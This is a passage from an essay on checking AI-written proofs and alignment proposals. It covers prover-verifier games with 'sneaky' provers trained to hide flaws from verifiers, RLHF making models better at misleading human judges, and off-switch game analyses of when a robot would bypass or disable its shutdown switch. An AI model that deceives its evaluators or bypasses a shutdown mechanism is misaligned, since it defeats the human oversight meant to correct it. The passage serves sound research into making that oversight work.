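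Changing the instructions can have a large effect that looks like better reviewing and mostly isn't. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gives results for LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, on research proposals that experts had classified as high or low in soundness. With an "aggressive" prompt, the model flagged far more of the bad ones:

| Prompt | Low-soundness proposals flagged | High-soundness proposals flagged |
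|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 0% |
| Aggressive | 55.6% | 25.6% |

d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of exactly 0. If we suppose that the standard prompt's true rate was 1%, its d′ was about 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the aggressive prompt. The prompts differed mostly in c, which fell from about 2.0 to 0.3 with the aggressive prompt. The model was not much better at telling good proposals from bad ones, but it had stopped approving nearly everything. This helped because the scores in *SoundnessBench* imply that about three quarters of these proposals were low in soundness, so the share of correct verdicts roughly doubled, from 30% to 60%. On a collection of mostly sound arguments, the same prompt would have made the model less accurate.

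There is less evidence on whether the form of a proof helps a model find errors. In the algebra paper described earlier, formalization exposed gaps that AI reviews of the prose had missed. That result favours formalization, but formalizing also involved days of extra work on the same proofs. A fair test would give a model equal time with each version.

### Training a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check

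When the author is also a model, its developers can try to train it to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school-level maths problems with known answers. They trained an author, called the prover, and a checker, called the verifier, and wanted two properties that neural networks can only approximate. *Completeness* means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In detection terms, the verifier should have no false alarms and a hit rate of 100%, even against an author who is trying to hide the flaw.

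Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers train a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both.
2. They train a much larger prover, telling it each time to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
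3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again, with both models reset to their original state.

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others to the same problem. Suppose that a prover writes four solutions, and the verifier's scores for them differ from their average as follows:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
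|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but obscure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets no reward for being right unless the verifier accepts its argument, which pushes it towards clear writing. The sneaky prover keeps producing new seeded flaws, aimed at whatever the current verifier still misses. This solves a problem in the experiments on human readers, where the flaws that experimenters invented were sometimes too easy to find.

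Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover for correct answers alone. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer, tried several approaches to each question and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After several rounds of training with the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and more often correct. No people took part in this training, so writing for a small model seems to have made the solutions clearer to humans as well.

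Training the prover to be checkable made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. A later paper puts the accuracy of the checkable prover at 60%, against 80% for one trained only to be correct. The method worked with verifiers roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured in computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting more robust and the solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that the method would have worked at those two sizes with other settings.

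School maths problems and 45-second judgements are very different from spending a week on a safety case. These results are also more than two years old and come from models in the GPT-4 family.

### How the sneaky solutions changed

Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single subtle flaw, such as mistranslating words into an equation. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part was a pilot study with design flaws.

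They also had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution separately. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find the bad portion. Anyone who has a model review an argument in pieces should therefore look at the lowest rating rather than the average, because a good author can surround one fatal step with many correct ones.

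Judging an argument by its worst piece makes false alarms more likely as the number of pieces grows. If a model wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of sound 50-step proofs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A person then has to examine the flagged steps, but there would be only one per proof on average, which is much less to read than the whole proof.

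### Approval as a reward

Rewarding a prover only for the verifier's approval, regardless of correctness, shows how much it can gain by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues used this reward to test their verifiers. They did not instruct the provers to give wrong answers, but a wrong answer that convinced the verifier received the same reward as a right one. They counted an attack as successful when the prover was getting fewer than 20% of its answers right. Verifiers a thousandth the size of the prover remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Those a hundredth its size withstood all the attacks after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps that the researchers allowed.

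People can also be the verifiers. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes per answer to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming tasks. The training had unintentionally made the model better at convincing people it was right, but no better at either task.

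These experiments had an answer key, so the researchers could see when reviewers' approval didn't match correctness. A developer who trains a model to write alignment proposals mostly won't have one. A proof checker can't verify a proposal's claims about the real system, so the reward for that part has to come from reviewers' judgments. If reviewers tend to accept what they read, training will favor the kinds of argument they accept most readily. Giving the same reviewers proposals with seeded flaws, which a sneaky author could write, would at least measure how often they accept flawed arguments.

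### Separating the solver from the explainer

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model find the answer and another explain it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a *solver* only to be correct, then train a *translator* to rewrite the solver's work for the verifier without changing the answer. They also tell a sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid it and write convincing arguments for wrong ones.

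On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the way that Kirchner and colleagues proposed was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of that gap may be because their version of the older method made the prover write its proof without thinking first. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee saw only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

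Because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, about 43% of the translations were tidy explanations of wrong answers. Training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer especially convincing. Whether that penalty is enough depends on how often readers can spot the error in the tidy version, which has not been measured. The translation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. A reviewer who approves it has approved the translator's argument, which may be enough for checking a theorem but not for finding out how the solver reasons.

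### People who rewrite AI proofs

People can also do the translator's job by hand, by rewriting an AI-written proof until others can follow it.

Simplifying a proof tests it more thoroughly than reading it does, because a reader can pass over a step that looks plausible, but someone who simplifies the step has to know what it contributes. Lamport similarly found errors when he restructured proofs he had believed. Trying to strengthen a result can also expose errors: Gillen and Harwood found their counterexample because they wanted a better constant, not because they doubted the theorem. An AI-written proof that experts have simplified and improved has therefore had more scrutiny than one that a referee has only approved.

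Lorell, by contrast, left the AI-assisted proof of the natural latents conjecture in Lean. This saved the work of rewriting it, but it gave readers little idea of *why* the conjecture is true, so they had little help in judging which similar claims are also true.

Rewriting a safety argument carries a risk that hardly matters in pure mathematics. An expert who tidies a proof will fix small gaps without mentioning them, and nobody minds if the theorem is correct. But suppose an AI-written argument defines "shut down" so that a system counts as shut down while copies of it keep running. A person rewriting it might substitute the ordinary meaning, find that the steps still look natural, and publish a clear argument that no longer describes the real system. The developers' evidence would still be about the original definition. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the definitions in the two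 versions line by line, even if the original proof is unreadable.

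## Writing an alignment proposal so that a hostile reviewer can check it

A reviewer who distrusts an alignment proposal first has to work out exactly what it claims. Authors can make this easier by stating the claim with all its quantifiers, listing in a table what the symbols stand for, numbering the assumptions, and including a very small example, a case where the result fails, and a statement of what would refute the claim. Nobody has tested these six conventions as a set, but each targets a kind of flaw that careful readers have missed, such as the unstated condition in the resampling theorem. A well-known result about whether an AI system would let people switch it off is short enough to rewrite this way.

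### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to benefit a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot can take the action it has in mind without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing its plan and waiting for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

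Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A human who always knows which case it is will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to the human yields 6 on average. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch enabled, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks. If the robot were certain that the action was worth +10, it would expect 10 from either acting or deferring, so it would gain nothing by deferring.

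Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designs are safer when machines have "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about their goals. Their theorem is correct, but a reviewer reading this summary has to work out which level is appropriate and which humans it applies to.

### The full claim and its symbols

With all its quantifiers, the theorem is:

> For every belief the robot could hold that allows the action to be either good or bad, and every human who stops the action exactly when it is bad, deferring to the human has a higher expected value for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off.

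The theorem covers only humans who never make a mistake, and it describes what the robot expects given its beliefs, not what actually happens. The summary could easily suggest the stronger, false claim that for every human there is some level of uncertainty at which the robot defers.

The next convention is to link each symbol to something outside the mathematics.

| Symbol | In the model | In the world |
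|---|---|---|
| U | Value of the action to the human | What the people affected would want, which nobody can measure directly |
| q | Robot's probability that U is positive, here 0.6 | An estimate inside a trained system, if it has one |
| s | "Off", with value 0 | Every copy of the system stops, and stopping does no harm |

The row for q exposes a possible equivocation. The paper starts by assuming that the robot's belief matches the true distribution of U, so q describes both how often such actions are good and how often the robot believes they are. The two can differ in a real system, and the robot's choice depends only on its belief.

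A table also helps readers who move between papers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) uses p for the probability that the human chooses correctly. Below, p is the probability that the human chooses wrongly, so a human with p = 0.9 is usually right in that paper and usually wrong here.

### Numbered assumptions

The theorem rests on six assumptions. The last column shows what can happen in the example if one of them is false and the others hold.

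| | Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The robot cares only about U. | A bonus of more than 10 for carrying out the action makes the robot act. |
| A2 | The human knows whether the action is good. | The robot may know something that the human doesn't, and do better alone. |
| A3 | The human never chooses wrongly. | With error probability p, deferring yields 6 − 10p. |
| A4 | Asking is free, and there is only one decision. | If asking costs more than 4, the robot acts. |
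| A5 | The human's decision is the only source of information about U. | The robot may disable the switch, find out elsewhere, and then decide. |
| A6 | The robot's model of its goal, the action and the human is correct. | The robot may be certain that a harmful action is good. |

The argument then has four steps:

1. If the action is good, the human allows it, so deferring yields as much as acting. (A2, A3, A4)
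2. If the action is bad, the human switches the robot off, so deferring yields 0. (A2, A3, A4)
3. So deferring is better than acting if the action may be bad, and better than switching off if it may be good. (1, 2)
4. The robot thinks that both are possible, so it defers. (3, A1, A5, A6)

The first two steps depend on A3, which is false of real people, so a reviewer will ask how wrong it can be before the argument fails. If the human errs with probability p in either case, deferring yields 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10, which is 6 − 10p. Acting yields 2, so deferring is better only if p is below 0.4. With a less reliable human, the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also discuss this, using the example of a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

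More uncertainty helps only up to a point. If the robot believes that good and bad are equally likely, acting and switching off both yield 0 and deferring yields 5 − 10p, so the robot defers whenever the human's error rate p is below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, deferring is never the best option, whatever the robot believes. Uncertainty that the evidence doesn't justify can also lower the payoff. Suppose that 90% of such actions are good and the human errs 20% of the time. Acting would yield 8 and deferring 7, so a robot programmed to treat the odds as even would defer and get 1 less on average than if it had acted.

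The single number p also combines two kinds of error. Let H be the human's hit rate, the share of bad actions they stop, and F their false alarm rate, the share of good actions they stop. Deferring then yields 2 + 4H − 6F, so it beats acting only if H is more than 1.5 times F. An overseer who stops too many good actions gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch. If the overseer approves everything, deferring and acting both yield 2, so the robot has no such reason, but the switch protects nobody. A proof that the robot will defer therefore doesn't show that deferring makes anyone safer.

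Other researchers have examined most of the remaining assumptions. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, looked at A3 and A4 and point out that in a game with several rounds, a robot that is switched off also loses the chance to learn and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention A5 in their conclusion as an important limitation, and numbering it lets the reviewer see which step it affects.

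### The smallest example

Working the same small example through every formula is dull, but it catches errors that general notation hides. For example, if a robot is certain that an action is worth 10 and the human allows it half the time, deferring yields 5 and acting yields 10, so the incentive to defer is −5. A formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give in the proof of a corollary yields +5 because its two cases are swapped, although the corollary itself is correct.

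As printed, the main theorem of Wängberg and colleagues gives deferring to a perfect human a value of 2 in the example instead of 6, because the symbol for a rational human appears where their proof has the one for an irrational human. Their printed condition for preferring to act can never hold, because it requires two terms to add up to more than zero and neither can be positive. The correct condition in the example is 6p > 4(1 − p), which again means that p is above 0.4. These slips don't affect the idea of the paper, but anyone who programmed a robot from the printed formulas would get the wrong behaviour.

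Small cases can also test definitions. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a different solution to the off-switch problem, which includes a goal of keeping the switch working. In the 2025 version of the paper, the switch works in a given state if waiting and then receiving the human's "off" leads to one of the agent-off states. But the paper defines the agent-off states to include every state that this sequence leads to. If the switch is disconnected and the system keeps running, the running state belongs to the set, so the switch counts as working. Nayebi calls the off states "absorbing", meaning that the system cannot leave them, and may intend this word to exclude the case, but the formula doesn't exclude it. Defining the off states separately, as those in which the system does nothing further, would fix the definition.

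An example with two outcomes can also mislead. In this one, the human is equally likely to err in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly consider humans who err more often when little is at stake, and such errors do less damage. The limit of 0.4 is specific to this example.

### A case where the result fails

A failing case is most useful if it breaks a single assumption that readers would otherwise accept. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give one in which the human makes no mistakes. A user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

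| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Only A2 is false here. If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, always asking would again be best and would yield 2.

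Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, the obvious remedy, can make the assistant defer less often. If the user ends up knowing everything relevant that the assistant knows, always asking is sure to be among the best policies, but a smaller gain in knowledge doesn't guarantee this.

### Carey's criticism

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues against A6. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a system learns what a human wants from what the human does. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or switch it off.

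In Carey's example, a system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In one system out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system values the risky option at either 2 or 54. This faulty system is uncertain about what the human wants, as the theorem requires, but it prefers the risky option either way and ignores the human's advice. In 5% of all cases, it therefore loses 50. Even if every other case yielded 2, the average payoff would be −0.6.

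Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the designers instead hard-code obedience, a human who recommends the safe option and then presses the switch gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for accepting shutdown makes even working systems shut down. A reward that exactly compensates for being switched off works if avoiding the switch leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the system slightly better off.

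None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the system's beliefs are right. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires an error-free model is a poor substitute for a working switch. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors.

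Carey's objection is about how much has to be right, and a short module is easier to get right than a complete description of what people might want. One reply, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, is that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) strengthens the objection with a proof that even if an assumption about how much a person discounts the future is only slightly wrong, the error in the goals that a system infers from that person's behaviour is not guaranteed to be small.

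Another reply is to change the design. Nayebi gives the system separate goals in strict order of priority. The task comes last, after goals such as deference, keeping the switch accessible and truthfulness. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach doesn't require the system to be uncertain about what people want. An error in the task reward should no longer override deference, but an error in the definition of deference or of a working switch still could. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe systems with the right kind of shutdown module within CIRL.

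When the assumptions are numbered, the reviewer and the proposal's defender can see that they disagree about assumption A6. They don't have to dispute the algebra, and the defender knows what further evidence to provide.

### What would refute the proposal

To refute the theorem, a critic would need a belief and a human that satisfy the assumptions, and for which deferring is no better than the alternatives. The proof rules this out. The proposal is a different matter, because it offers the theorem as a reason to expect a real system to keep its off switch. Its author could write:

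> We will withdraw this claim if, in tests on actions whose value we know, the overseers' hit rate is less than 1.5 times their false alarm rate, or if the system bypasses them in any test where its own estimates favour asking.

The tests need actions of known value because an overseer who stops an action may have noticed a danger or made a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. The second condition also requires a way to read the system's estimates. An author who doesn't have one should say so, because the claim about that system can't yet be tested.

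### Costs and empty compliance

An author can follow all six conventions and still leave the reviewer with nothing to check.

| Convention | Flaw it exposes | Cost to the author | Empty compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quantifiers | A conclusion stronger than the theorem | The claim becomes longer and less impressive | Giving the exact claim once and the loose one in the abstract |
| Symbol table | A term with two meanings, or with none outside the model | Admitting that nobody can measure some quantities | Writing "U: utility" |
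| Numbered assumptions | A missing or false assumption | Extra length, and renumbering after each revision | Citing every assumption at every step |
| Smallest example | Slips in formulas and empty definitions | An hour or two of arithmetic | Choosing numbers that make every option equal |
| Failing case | An assumption that matters more than it seems to | Giving critics their best example | Choosing an absurd case, such as a human who flips coins |
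| Refutation | A claim that no evidence could count against | Perhaps having to withdraw it | Naming a test that nobody can run |

Reviewers can counter some of these evasions. If an author cites every assumption everywhere, the reviewer can pick one and ask for a case where only that assumption is false. An author who can't give such a case may not need the assumption, or may not understand what it does. Reviewers can also supply the numbers for the example themselves. The symbol table is hardest to check, because only someone who knows the real system can tell whether "an estimate inside a trained system" refers to anything.

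The conventions work poorly for early ideas, because a researcher who has to define every term before publishing may never post a vague but useful suggestion. It makes sense to require the conventions only when someone offers a result as a reason to trust a system.

### What alignment venues ask for

No venue for alignment theory seems to require numbered assumptions, a symbol table or a failing case. The new Alignment Journal comes closest, though it doesn't prescribe a format. It asks for theorems, frameworks or arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and for serious caveats to appear somewhere prominent, such as the abstract. It also welcomes counterexamples and refutations of published results.

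The Alignment Journal also plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, and to let them ask clarifying questions before they write a full review. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will write a public abstract that includes its weaknesses. In a trial at a 2025 conference, one such abstract included the warning that a paper's theorems "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny". Such a warning helps readers, but it doesn't identify which step depends on which assumption. In the neighbouring field of learning theory, the ALT conference's *Submission instructions* require authors to present their contributions and outline their main arguments in the first 12 pages.

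Prizes have mostly rewarded new results. The research organisation ALTER offered $50,000 for work on its mathematical approach to alignment, with a deadline in October 2023. Winning entries needed a theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected definition. The Alignment Research Center's contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, left more room for criticism. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* praises its format for encouraging people to present their reasoning as an exchange between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a way it could fail. *Why not offer a multi million billion dollar prize* suggests tournaments with separate prizes for the best builders and breakers. Echo Prize offers a bounty for reimplementing a well-known alignment experiment from scratch to check for errors, but the bounty doesn't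 cover theorems.

A required format wouldn't guarantee compliance either. Medical journals have had CONSORT, a standard list of what to report about a clinical trial, since 1996. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an analysis of 463 abstracts from five leading journals, which found that the abstracts followed CONSORT only 67% of the time.

### A trial of the conventions

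A randomised trial could test whether the conventions help reviewers. The experimenters would collect short alignment proposals that experts consider sound, and put one flaw into a copy of each. They would write every version both in ordinary prose and under the conventions. Each reviewer would read the flawed version of one proposal and the sound version of another, in random order, both in the same randomly assigned format.

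The seeded flaws should cover definitions, assumptions, inferences and conclusions, since an argument can go wrong in any of them. For the off-switch game, the definition could count a disconnected switch as working, the assumptions could omit that asking the human does not itself reduce utility, the inference could swap the formula's cases, or the conclusion could be that an uncertain robot never disables its switch. The explicit version must read as if its author hadn't noticed the flaw. If A4 is missing, for example, the first two steps should cite only A2 and A3, because a blank line would reveal the omission.

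Seeding errors has precedents. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers put ten errors into each of five medical papers, with the authors' permission, and published the list of errors. But *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials at medical journals, found only two trials that used manuscripts with added errors.

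A reviewer would get credit only for locating the seeded flaw, and people who don't know which format the reviewer read should judge whether an objection identifies that flaw. Reviewers should also rate how likely each proposal is to be flawed, so that the analysis doesn't depend on one threshold for calling a proposal flawed. All reviewers should have the same amount of time, because the explicit version takes longer to read and the comparison should count that against it.

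Suppose that reviewers find 45% of the flaws in prose proposals and 65% in proposals that follow the conventions. The trial needs about 96 reviewers per format, or 192 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Testing whether reviewers have become better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones, as measured by d′, requires a larger trial. If the false alarm rate also rose from 20% to 37%, d′ would be the same in both formats, and reviewers would be finding more flaws only because they were more suspicious. With 96 sound proposals per format, the trial would have only about a 75% chance of detecting that rise. If false alarms stayed at 20%, detecting the improvement in d′ would take roughly 220 reviewers per format.

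At the Alignment Journal's tentative base rate of $100 plus $20 a page, 440 people reviewing two five-page proposals each would cost $176,000, and recruiting that many qualified people would be harder than raising the money. If each reviewer judged four flawed proposals and their results were only weakly correlated with one another (0.1 within each reviewer), about 32 reviewers per format would be enough to detect the rise in hit rate. But reviewers who keep finding flaws will start to expect them, so both groups need the same mixture of flawed and sound proposals and the same information about that mixture.

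The experimenters could also randomly give half of each group specific questions, such as "Describe a case in which A3 is false and the robot still defers". *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) used a similar four-group design to separate the effect of a checklist from that of an extra statistical reviewer. Here, the design would show whether the format helps reviewers who already have good questions. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may behave differently from those at a journal, a problem that *The present and future of peer review* raises for such trials in general.

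This trial would not measure any benefit to authors, who may find their own mistakes while filling in the tables, as Lamport did when he numbered his steps. That would need a second experiment, in which researchers receive rough notes containing a flawed argument and write it up in one format or the other. The result would be how many of them notice the flaw before a reviewer sees it.
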